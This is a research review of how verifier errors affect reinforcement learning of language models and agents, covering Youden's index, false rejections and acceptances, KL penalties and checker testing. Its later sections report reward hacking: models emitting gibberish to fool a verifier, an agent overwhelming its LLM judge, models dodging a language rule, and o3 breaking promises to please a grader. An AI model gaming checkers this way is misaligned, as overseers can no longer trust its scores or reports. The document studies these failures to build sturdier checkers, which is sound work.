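*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses Youden's index, J, to predict how a noisy checker affects GRPO. A perfect checker has a J of 1. At 0, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, so the reward carries no information about correctness. Below 0, wrong answers earn more on average than correct ones.

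GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward, which leaves the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers unchanged. It then divides by the standard deviation, σ, so a correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by J/σ on average.

If a checker rejects 80% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, J is 0.2. When half of the model's answers are correct, 10% of all answers earn the reward, so σ is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. The gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is then 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. With a perfect checker, σ would be 0.5 and the gap would be 2. The signal keeps a third of its strength, more than the 20% expected from J alone, because the noisy rewards also vary less. But when 90% of the model's answers are correct, the signal keeps only about 16%.

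These figures assume large groups. In the file-listing example, with groups of eight, 43% of groups give no signal with exact match, compared with less than 1% with a perfect checker.

As long as J is positive, the training signal still favors correct answers. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast a model learns but not the accuracy it reaches if trained for long enough without a KL penalty. That could take very long, though. In their equations, the model's error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the checker never rejects a correct answer, and in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. With false rejections, halving the remaining errors therefore requires doubling the total training time instead of increasing it by about 40%.

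### Flipping the verdicts of software tests

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. A program ran the tests on each solution and then flipped some verdicts at random. They trained for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty, ran each setting five times, and measured success on 594 other problems. The model solved 12.8% of these before training.

| J | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Solved after training |
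|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As the theory predicts, the model improved clearly when J was positive, barely changed when J was 0, and collapsed when J was negative. But none of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one. Rad and colleagues take no position on whether longer training would have closed the gap.

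The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances harm training more than false rejections do. This may be because the model was usually wrong, so a checker that accepts many wrong answers makes the rewards vary a lot, and GRPO divides by that variation. At the model's starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 with false rejections alone and 0.7 with false acceptances alone. The two values are equal when half of the answers are correct, and above that accuracy false rejections weaken the signal more. The model never reached that point in the experiment, so the results don't show that false rejections are less harmful for a model that already does well.

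Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also varied the two error rates separately, but warn that their design can't establish which error is generally worse. They found that the effect of errors depended on how they were distributed. When they trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each and flipped 10% of the verdicts, the best score was 90.0% without noise, 89.1% when each flip reversed the verdicts on a whole group of solutions, and 86.4% when the flips hit single solutions.

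Reversing every reward in a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens to one group in ten, 80% of the signal remains on average. Flipping the reward for a single solution also changes the average and standard deviation for the rest of its group, so the damage is harder to predict. The single-solution setting was run only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### A KL penalty can make the loss permanent

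Rad and colleagues' "rate, not fate" result doesn't hold with a KL penalty. In the earlier theory of where training ends, a perfect verifier multiplies the odds of a correct action by `e^(1/β)`. Random errors reduce that factor to `e^(J/β)`, so a J of 0.2 has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight β by five.

In the file-listing example, the model chose a correct command 60% of the time before training. With `β` at 0.5, a perfect verifier raises that to 92%, but a verifier that rejects 80% of correct commands at random raises it only to 69%. More training wouldn't help, because 69% is the optimum with that verifier. At the common setting of 0.001, the false rejections barely change the end point. This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by σ, but Rad and colleagues include it and also find that the end point depends on J.

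A fixed training budget can have a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. Those runs also lacked GRPO's usual clipping. Restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the setup probably caused part of the drop.

### Exact match always rejects the same actions

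The formula for J assumes that every correct action runs the same risk of rejection, but exact match always rejects `find /dirpath -print` when the expert typed `ls -R /dirpath`. Literal comparison of tool calls has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) lists field order, number formats and the handling of empty values among the harmless differences between calls. A model that habitually includes an empty optional field would lose the reward at every such step.

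One can still calculate J for exact match. If the expert was right, exact match accepts no wrong actions, so J is 1 minus the miss rate. In the file-listing example, the miss rate is 83%, so J is 0.17. The table uses the same theory of where training ends to compare exact match with a checker that rejects 83% of correct commands at random.

| Reward | Correct, `β` = 0.5 | `find` or `tree`, `β` = 0.5 | Correct, `β` = 0.1 | `find` or `tree`, `β` = 0.1 |
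|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 91.7% | 76.4% | Over 99.9% | 83.3% |
| Random rejection of 83% | 67.7% | 56.4% | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| Exact match | 75.6% | 30.5% | Over 99.9% | 0.02% |

Exact match produces a more accurate model than random rejection at the same initial rate, because the model can avoid exact match's rejections by copying the expert's actions, which wouldn't reduce random rejections. But in doing so, the model stops using `find` and `tree`, which the random checker leaves in their original proportions. J therefore describes the strength of the signal at the start of training, but is of little use for predicting the result of training with exact match.

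If the expert made a mistake at a step, exact match rejects every correct action and rewards the mistake, so J is negative at that step even if it is positive on average.

Rad and colleagues' equations predict that GRPO without a KL penalty eventually makes the model settle on the correct answer it preferred at the start, even with a perfect checker. In the example, that would be `find`, and random rejections wouldn't change that. Exact match would make the model settle on `ls -R`, which it used only a third as often. This does no harm if the two commands are equally good wherever the agent works, but the rejections would still have changed what the model learns as well as how fast it learns.

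Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored a small Qwen model's answers to math questions in almost 25,000 groups of eight and found that the checker's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight such answers give about as much information about the errors as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. Two likely reasons are that a model tends to write all its answers to a question in the same format and that some questions are harder than others. Xin didn't separate the two effects.

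Yet strict matching did little harm with these short answers. It rewarded 24.7% of them, compared with 26.3% under the most lenient rule, so it rejected roughly 6% of what the lenient rule accepted. Switching between the two rules changed the sign of an advantage in fewer than 1% of groups. Strict matching can reject a far larger share of correct actions when an agent has several good commands to choose from.

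### How models respond to a pattern of rejections

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random and systematic verifier errors in a controlled experiment. It calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or a feature of the output. A model can learn to avoid a systematic rejection.

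They trained models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check the answers perfectly. They then deliberately added errors to the checking. The rules for systematic errors depended on whether the answer contained `\[`, which opens a displayed formula in LaTeX. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and trained for 500 steps.

| Correct answers rejected | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
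|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| 20%, at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| 50%, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| All those with `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| All those without `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of false rejections, whether random or systematic, as a delay in training. That description fits Qwen, which lost at most 1.5 points, better than OLMo, which was 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when half of its correct answers were randomly rejected. They found the same broad pattern when they repeated the runs with other random seeds, but the runs had a fixed length, so they can't establish that OLMo would have caught up.

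OLMo lost only half a point when the checker rejected every correct answer containing `\[`. It learned to leave the symbol out, and from then on the checker was accurate. The model in the file-listing calculation avoids rejection in the same way, but here the change does no harm because it only removes a formatting symbol.

A harsher rule rejected every correct answer in English. At first the checker rejected nearly all correct answers, and learning started much later. Then both models began producing answers that avoided the rule. Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that stopped the language detector from classifying its answers as English. Both models became better at arithmetic, but they also learned these unwanted habits.

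A model can find such a way around a rule only if it occasionally produces an accepted answer. If a checker rejects everything in some domain, every group in that domain scores zero and the model learns nothing from it. Egashira and colleagues point out that training on such a domain can at best reach a plateau, though they didn't run that experiment. Wei and colleagues ran something close to it when they rewarded a model for exactly matching whole bug fixes. Its average reward was still near zero at the end of training.

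### When a rejection does no harm

Some false rejections matter much less than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which wrong rewards slow down policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. In their simplest case, the model keeps a score for each possible output, and a higher score makes the output more likely. During training, the score changes at this rate:

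`probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)`

A wrong reward has little effect if the model hardly ever produces the output it applies to. If an agent would use `tree` once in a million attempts, rejecting it makes almost no difference. The formal guarantee is narrow, however, because the output's probability must be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

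Shang and colleagues also classify an undeservedly low reward as usually harmless, because an output with a below-average reward generally doesn't gain probability, but they make an exception for outputs that deserve the highest reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, every acceptable action deserves the highest reward, so their result doesn't show that it is harmless to reject `find`, which the model in the example uses 30% of the time.

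Rejecting an action that works can even help training if the action is mediocre. Shang and colleagues prove that when a mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one, giving it the reward it deserves can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. The mediocre output gains probability first, and the model gets stuck on it. In a simulation, they gave the best output a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The model reached the best output sooner when they lowered the mediocre output's reward to −1. For an agent, the mediocre output might be a detour that still finishes the task. Hu and colleagues kept only the shortest recordings in their kitchen experiment, so exact match there would have rejected such detours.

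The theorem covers a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, whereas GRPO estimates gradients from samples. Shang and colleagues therefore also used GRPO to train Qwen3 1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit, which gave half the reward for each instruction, could lead it to learn only the easier one. An all-or-nothing reward, given only to answers that followed both, could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, either reward worked. In some other runs, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

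Partial credit did best with all three models in the tool-calling experiments by Qian and colleagues. The mixed results above suggest that this ranking could change if one part of a call is much easier for a model than the rest.

### The pattern across 58 studies

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they also lower final accuracy when there is a fixed budget or a KL penalty. The worst outcomes come from false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. False rejections withhold a signal without rewarding bad work, so they usually do less damage.

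False rejections still do some damage. The survey counts ordinary rule-based false rejections among the errors that slow early learning and lower the final score, which is consistent with the two-to-three-point gain from rechecking rejected answers with TinyV. It also reports damage outside the training task. After training with uncorrected errors in the study by Cai and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 43.9 on a set of school science questions, down from 73.9.

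The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Qwen may be unusually tolerant of bad rewards:

- Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the trainer flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.
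- Completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.
- Given the first 60% of a problem from that benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It had probably seen many of the problems before.

If a model improves under random rewards, its success with a faulty checker is weak evidence that the checker's errors are harmless.

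### Evidence from training agents

Two projects have studied verification in agent training, so Gupta and Joshi's claim that such studies do not yet exist is too strong. *PivotRL* compared exact match with a more forgiving verifier, which added 2.34 points, and Yang and colleagues tested ways to reduce the effect of mismatches on phone and web agents. Neither project reports a rate of false rejection, so their results cannot relate that rate to a loss in performance.

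Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did measure their judge's errors. They trained agents to operate macOS, Windows and Linux desktops. After each attempt, a vision-language model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. They estimated both of the judge's error rates on separate tasks and applied the backward correction from mathematics, which subtracts `f_acc` from the verdict and divides the result by J.

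Averaged over three benchmarks, the success rate of agents trained on corrected rewards was 12.6 points higher than that of the untrained agent and 5.1 points higher than that of agents trained on the raw verdicts. Training on the raw verdicts therefore raised the success rate by about 7.5 points despite their errors, as expected when J is positive.

It is less clear why the correction helped. As in mathematics, it only rescales the reward and adds a constant, turning 1 into 1.125 and 0 into −0.125 if both error rates are 10%, so it can't identify which verdicts were wrong. Egashira and colleagues say that a similar method by Cai and colleagues effectively changes the learning rate. The same may be true here, and a run with larger raw rewards would have tested this. The judge also made both kinds of error, so the result doesn't isolate the harm from false rejections.

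*VeriCUA* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. Its verifier can look for evidence in the software before judging an agent's work. A version that relied on prompting alone rejected 10.0% of successful attempts, while a trained version rejected 4.6%. With up to four attempts per task, the agent solved 43.93% of tasks before training, 45.71% after training with the prompted verifier, and 47.14% after training with the trained one. These percentages are consistent with a test of 280 tasks, which would make the difference between the two verifiers' results four tasks. The trained verifier was also more accurate overall, so fewer false rejections may not be the only reason for the small gain.

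None of these studies compares random with systematic rejection in an agent. A developer could compare them by training one agent with exact match and another with a verifier that rejects the same share of correct actions at random. If the file-listing calculation applies to this test, the exact-match agent would make fewer mistakes in familiar situations but would learn fewer ways to do each step.

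## Whether wider acceptance invites gaming

Under exact match, a model can earn an undeserved reward only by copying an expert's mistake. A checker that accepts more actions will usually accept some wrong ones too, and reinforcement learning makes any rewarded action more likely, including the wrong ones. Most of the evidence on how much damage this does comes from mathematics, with a few cases from agents.

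### Accurate checkers that training exploited

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on a strong open model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.99 on every dataset. Average recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, so the checkers rejected an average of 7% to 14% of correct answers.

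To recover those answers, they had a language model recheck whatever the rules rejected, as in TinyV. One version of this hybrid used a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and another used the same model fine-tuned to check answers. The table shows how each checker did on a fixed set of answers, and the best average score that a 7-billion-parameter model reached on six mathematics benchmarks after training with that checker.

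| Checker | Precision | Recall | Best score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.995 | 0.935 | 55.0 |
| Rules plus general model | 0.986 | 0.968 | 57.3 |
| Rules plus fine-tuned model | 0.983 | 0.973 | 55.6 |

The two hybrids perform almost identically on fixed answers, but they behaved very differently in training. After about 450 steps with the fine-tuned checker, the training reward rose sharply, while a separate score from GPT-4o did not rise and later fell steeply. The model had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text instead of an answer. The 55.6 comes from the best point in that run, so it understates the collapse.

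The same checker failed on two other datasets. On harder mathematics questions, the reward and the GPT-4o score diverged at about step 400, and the best result was 55.5, compared with 58.7 with rules alone. On general science questions, the two diverged at about step 200. The model then scored 35.9% on a science benchmark, below both its 36.4% before training and the 41.4% it reached with rules alone.

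Fine-tuning a checker does not always lead to this. A hybrid that used general-verifier, a checker fine-tuned by another group, beat the rules on both datasets, scoring 60.6% and 45.0%. In these experiments, wider acceptance helped as long as the model did not learn to exploit the checker.

Huang and colleagues then tried to fool a range of checkers. They paired 471 questions with 13 kinds of fake answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and text asserting that the answer was correct. The general model accepted 24% of the empty symbols and 21% of the gibberish, although the model in training had not exploited it. The fine-tuned version accepted 30% and 11%. Such a test can show that a checker is weak, but it did not predict which of these two would fail in training. The researchers suggest that the model in training was not yet capable enough to exploit the general checker, in which case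 a stronger one might.

Larger checkers were harder to fool on average, but a mathematics model with 72 billion parameters still accepted 12.0% of the fakes, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size.

xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning, was the most resistant. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of fake. In a training run that used xVerify as a backup to the rules, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o score. The trained model got 21.7% on a set of competition problems, compared with 20.4% for the best of the other runs on the same data. This is one run in one field, but it is a good reason to prefer a checker that outputs only a verdict.

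### Why a rare error can take over

A fixed test measures a checker's mistakes only on answers that models already write. If no model writes gibberish, accepting gibberish doesn't lower the checker's score. During training, the model's answers change in response to the checker, so the false-acceptance rate can rise and J can fall even though the checker stays the same.

The earlier theory of where training ends helps explain when this matters most. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a KL penalty, training preserves the relative probabilities of the rewarded outputs. Suppose the model writes a fake answer once in a thousand attempts, and the checker always accepts it:

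| Correct answers before training | Fake answers before training | Fakes as a share of rewarded answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0% | 0.1% | 100% |

Fake answers that the verifier accepts stay rare on easy questions because correct answers earn nearly all the reward. When the model cannot solve a question, only a fake can earn the reward. If one appears alongside seven rejected answers, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a lone correct answer.

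A real model uses the same weights for every question, so a trick it learns on hard questions can spread to easy ones, especially if the trick works on any question. Huang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the original proportions from changing.

This calculation suggests that, in agent training, a lenient checker is most dangerous at steps where the model rarely finds a good action. Exact match also provides the least signal at those steps, and developers have the strongest reason to accept more actions there.

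### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, found a similar exploit while training an agent. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents carry out tasks with simulated phone apps, such as email, calendars and shopping. For each task, annotators specify the shortest sequence of write actions, meaning actions that change something. The checker ignores lookups, so the agent can search in any way it likes, and then works through several comparisons:

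1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool. The counts must match the annotation.
2. It pairs each annotated action with one of the agent's. Arguments such as an email's identification number must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text is equivalent.
3. It checks that the agent respected dependencies between actions and, where the task sets a time, acted within the permitted window.

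This method still compares actions with a reference, but far more flexibly than exact match. It also shares a weakness with exact match, since an agent fails if it sends a message with a different messaging app from the annotated one.

The exploit appeared in search tasks, where the only write action is the final message to the user. The agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complex code-like text that contained no useful information. The text overwhelmed the language model checking the message, and the model accepted it. Froger and colleagues added a check on the message's style that works the same way for every task, and this stopped the exploit in later training runs.

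They do not report how far the reward and real success had diverged, so the case shows that an agent can find such an exploit but not how much harm it does. It is still a close parallel to turn-level training on messages, where a model also writes one piece of free text and a judge decides whether to reward it.

The rest of the checker greatly limited the judge's mistakes. Froger and colleagues used 450 hand-labelled runs to compare the full checker with a prompt that gave the same language model all the actions and criteria at once.

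| Checker | Agreement with human labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Full checker | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

When the language model judged runs on its own, nearly half of those it accepted had failed. The full checker gave the model narrower questions and left the rest to a program, which reduced both false acceptances and false rejections. A developer can therefore accept more correct runs without always accepting more failed ones. But the labelled runs came from agents attempting the benchmark, so 0.99 does not measure how well the checker resists an agent that is learning to get past it.

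A more capable judge may not be enough either. In *VeriCUA*, judges could inspect the software after a computer-use agent had finished. They agreed with the true outcome 68% to 70% of the time, whether they used a 4-billion-parameter model or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Training the small model to decide what to inspect and when to stop raised its agreement to 74%.

### Extra changes that earn full reward

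Persuasive text can't affect outcome checks written as ordinary programs, but these checks can miss things an agent should not have done. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) looked for such gaps in two environments that researchers use for both testing and training.

Abrich planted errors in correct runs by hand. Some edits left out part of the task or changed a value. Others kept the task intact but added a change nobody had asked for. A separate inspection of the stored data confirmed what each edit had done, because repeating an action sometimes has no effect.

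Both checkers rejected all 252 runs that were incorrect because work was missing or wrong, but AppWorld's tests accepted some runs with unrequested changes. Abrich repeated the last write action in 48 AppWorld tasks built from 16 templates. The repeat added data in five templates, and the tests detected it in three. In the other two, runs that sent a coworker the same payment request twice, or added the same song to a queue twice, passed every test. One extra test per template, which counted the new records, rejected all six of these runs and still accepted the correct ones.

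In WorkArena, agents fill in business forms. When the checker ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent had also filled in a field outside the task. The checker was meant to detect such changes, but the evidence usually disappeared when the page reloaded. Checking after every entry caught most cases but missed all eight in which the agent filled in an extra text or reference field last. When Abrich stored the evidence outside the page, a copy of the checker rejected all 12 runs with an extra edit and accepted all 12 correct ones.

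Three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the payment template, and all three compute rewards from the test results. Under their formulas, an attempt with the duplicate request earns the same full reward as a correct one. If every attempt in a GRPO group passes, training neither encourages nor discourages the duplicate. If only one of eight attempts passes and it contains the duplicate, every step in that attempt, including the duplicate, gets an advantage of +2.65.

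Abrich trained no model, so it is unknown whether this happens in practice. Agents sometimes repeat the call unprompted. Of 249 earlier AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 made the identical call twice, and six of those left two identical requests in the database. But all 29 runs failed their tests. Abrich also chose the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the counts don't measure how common such gaps are. Abrich runs a company that makes tools for checking the effects of automated actions.

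In research that Abrich reviews, frontier models given only the task description could pass 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks without doing the work. Abrich also reviews research in synthetic agent environments, where making half of the training checkers too permissive lowered the trained model's true capability by seven points. This result is the most direct evidence that false acceptances harm agent training, although the researchers made the checkers faulty on purpose.

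Some other checkers would catch a duplicate payment, including *StateForge*'s penalty for unrequested changes, τ-bench's comparison of databases and Gaia2's count of write actions.

### Repairing checkers between rounds

Developers can also look for faulty checkers as training proceeds. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOpt*, use an AI coding agent to build training environments for a smaller model, including the simulated software, the tasks and the checkers. The process runs for ten rounds:

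1. The coding agent analyses what the smaller model does well and badly, and chooses skills to train.
2. Other agents build environments for those skills, and the smaller model attempts some of the tasks.
3. A separate reviewing agent examines the code, the tasks and the attempts. It either accepts the environment or returns it for repair, with at most three reviews.
4. The smaller model trains on the accepted tasks with GRPO, and the results guide the next round.

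In one environment, the model had to archive certain files before deleting them. The reviewer found that the model could pass even if it also created an unwanted archive. The repaired checker compares the entire set of files with the expected result and also checks which actions the model took.

Another repair initially made a check too strict. The task required the model to ask which booking a customer meant before cancelling it, but the checker also rewarded a lucky guess. The first repair required the model to ask for clarification and to use a question mark. A second review removed the question mark requirement, since a person can ask for clarification without one.

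The table gives average scores on three tool-use benchmarks. The coding agent in the third column had the same task budget but could choose how to build and revise environments.

| Model in training | Before training | Coding agent alone | Environments built once | EnvOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 22.1% | 20.3% | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 28.6% | 21.6% | 32.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 32.2% | 31.0% | 34.7% | 38.5% |

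These gains come from the whole method. EnvOpt is also better at choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. On average, 58.5% of its tasks produced different rewards within a group, compared with 21.4% for the coding agent alone. When the researchers used only the part that builds and reviews environments, scores were higher than the coding agent's on all three benchmarks, but on each benchmark another part used alone scored higher still. The researchers document the checker repairs as individual cases, so the number of points that came from better checkers is unknown.

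### A checker that reads only the tool's name

Many turn-level verifiers are much simpler than these. *PivotRL*'s verifier for software tasks, for example, would reward an agent for opening any file at a step where the expert opened the file with the faulty function.

Suppose a model opens the right file 30% of the time, opens a wrong one 45% of the time, and uses an unsuitable tool in the remaining 25%. In a typical group of eight calls, two open the right file, four open a wrong one, and two use an unsuitable tool. GRPO gives each of the six calls that open a file an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other two −1.73, so training encourages opening a wrong file as much as opening the right one.

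According to the theory of where training ends, the model can never open the right file more than 40% of the time, however weak the KL penalty is, because the two kinds of file call keep their ratio of two to three. With `β` at 0.5, it reaches 38%. Assuming that the expert's call is the only good one, exact match would raise this to 76% at the same `β` and close to 100% with a weaker penalty, so accepting too many calls does more harm at this step than accepting too few.

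Real training may not follow this calculation. The model may get better at choosing files through what it learns at other steps, or because choosing the right tool takes some of the same skills as choosing the right file. PivotRL's software score did rise, though less than SFT's.

A tool-name check accepts wrong arguments because it compares only the tool's name. This may explain the gap to SFT, and a longer run might lead the model to get more arguments wrong, but both ideas are conjectures. Turn-level training could make such errors harder to notice, since the episode doesn't continue far enough for a wrong file to cause problems. One could test both conjectures by training on the same turns with and without an argument check and tracking how many rewarded calls have wrong arguments over the course of training.

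Gaia2's checker also compares tool names first, but only to reject runs that don't match. The remaining runs must still pass the argument checks. With little extra work, a turn-level verifier could also check arguments that have one right value, such as an order number, and leave a judge to compare the rest.

### From gaming a checker to seeking its approval

Concern about narrow proxies long predates language-model agents. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent that steered a boat in a racing game. The agent went round in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race.

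A language model can also form beliefs about how its work will be scored. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would be rewarded and acts on that. The boat was reward hacking without such reasoning. A model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it considers cheating on a test, decides that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly. A better checker can prevent the cheating without changing why the model behaves well.

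*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a model follows its grader that does not rely on the model admitting its reasons. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The more their behaviour differed, the more the model was following the grader.

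They applied this to two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader valued completion | Broke the promise when the grader valued honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's coding style preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or developers. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit its rewards raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 points to 86. This suggests that learning to exploit one checker may make a model more responsive to checkers in general.

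The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) provides a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The aim is to identify the pressures that do this for misaligned traits, so that developers can address them.

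Neither project was designed to compare exact match with verifier-based rewards, so their results don't show which is less open to gaming. Exact match leaves fewer opportunities for reward hacking, but a model could still seek the reward by guessing what the expert did instead of working out what the task needs. A developer choosing a reward for single tool calls has more reason to worry about ordinary false acceptances, which researchers have measured directly, than about gaming.

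### Testing a checker before training

A developer can test a checker by altering actions whose correct verdict is known. Some alterations should leave the action acceptable, and others should make it wrong. Froger and colleagues tested their checker this way before using hand-labelled runs. The table applies this test to two of the running examples, with three simple checkers. In the table, the agent has one tool for shell commands and one for searches, and the similarity checker accepts scores above 0.6.

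| Sampled action | Correct verdict | Exact match | Tool name only | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find /dirpath -print` | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| `ls -r /dirpath` | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| "Sydney Opera House architect wins Pritzker" | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| "Renzo Piano Pritzker Prize year" | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |

The similarity checker gets all four wrong. Exact match and the tool-name check each get two right, but they make opposite mistakes, so a developer should record false rejections and false acceptances separately.

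The AppWorld and WorkArena results suggest adding test cases where the agent completes the task but also does something extra, such as repeating a payment. The developer should confirm from the stored data that each alteration had the intended effect. If a language model takes part in the check, the set should also include empty and meaningless outputs. But as Froger and colleagues point out, such tests catch only the behaviour that somebody thought of.

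### Keeping a trusted score outside training

A second score that is never used as a reward makes unexpected exploits easier to find. At each saved point in training, Huang, Zeng and colleagues sampled answers to 1,000 training questions and compared the checker's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts. They had first compared GPT-4o with two human annotators on 1,000 answers and found close agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

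A sample of 1,000 answers is large enough to detect a fairly small gap between the two scores. If the scores disagree on 5% of the answers, the standard error of the difference between their averages is at most `√(0.05 / 1000)`, or about 0.7 percentage points. A gap of two points would be unlikely to arise by chance, and the gap of about 20 points in the science experiment would be easy to detect. A small, constant gap may only reflect the checker's usual errors, but a gap that keeps growing suggests that the model is learning to exploit them.

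For an agent trained one turn at a time, the natural second score is its success on complete tasks it has not trained on. This is worth measuring even with a strict reward. In Yang and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the reward for matching recorded phone and web actions kept rising after benchmark success began to fall.

The second score loses its value if developers keep adjusting the training to improve it. *EnvOpt* therefore divides each benchmark in two. The coding agent sees results from one part after every round, while the other part stays hidden until the end.

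If the scores diverge, the most useful outputs to read are those that the checker accepted and the trusted score rejected, because they show what the model has learned to exploit. The developer can add them to the set of altered actions, then repair the checker and resume training from a version of the model saved before the scores diverged.
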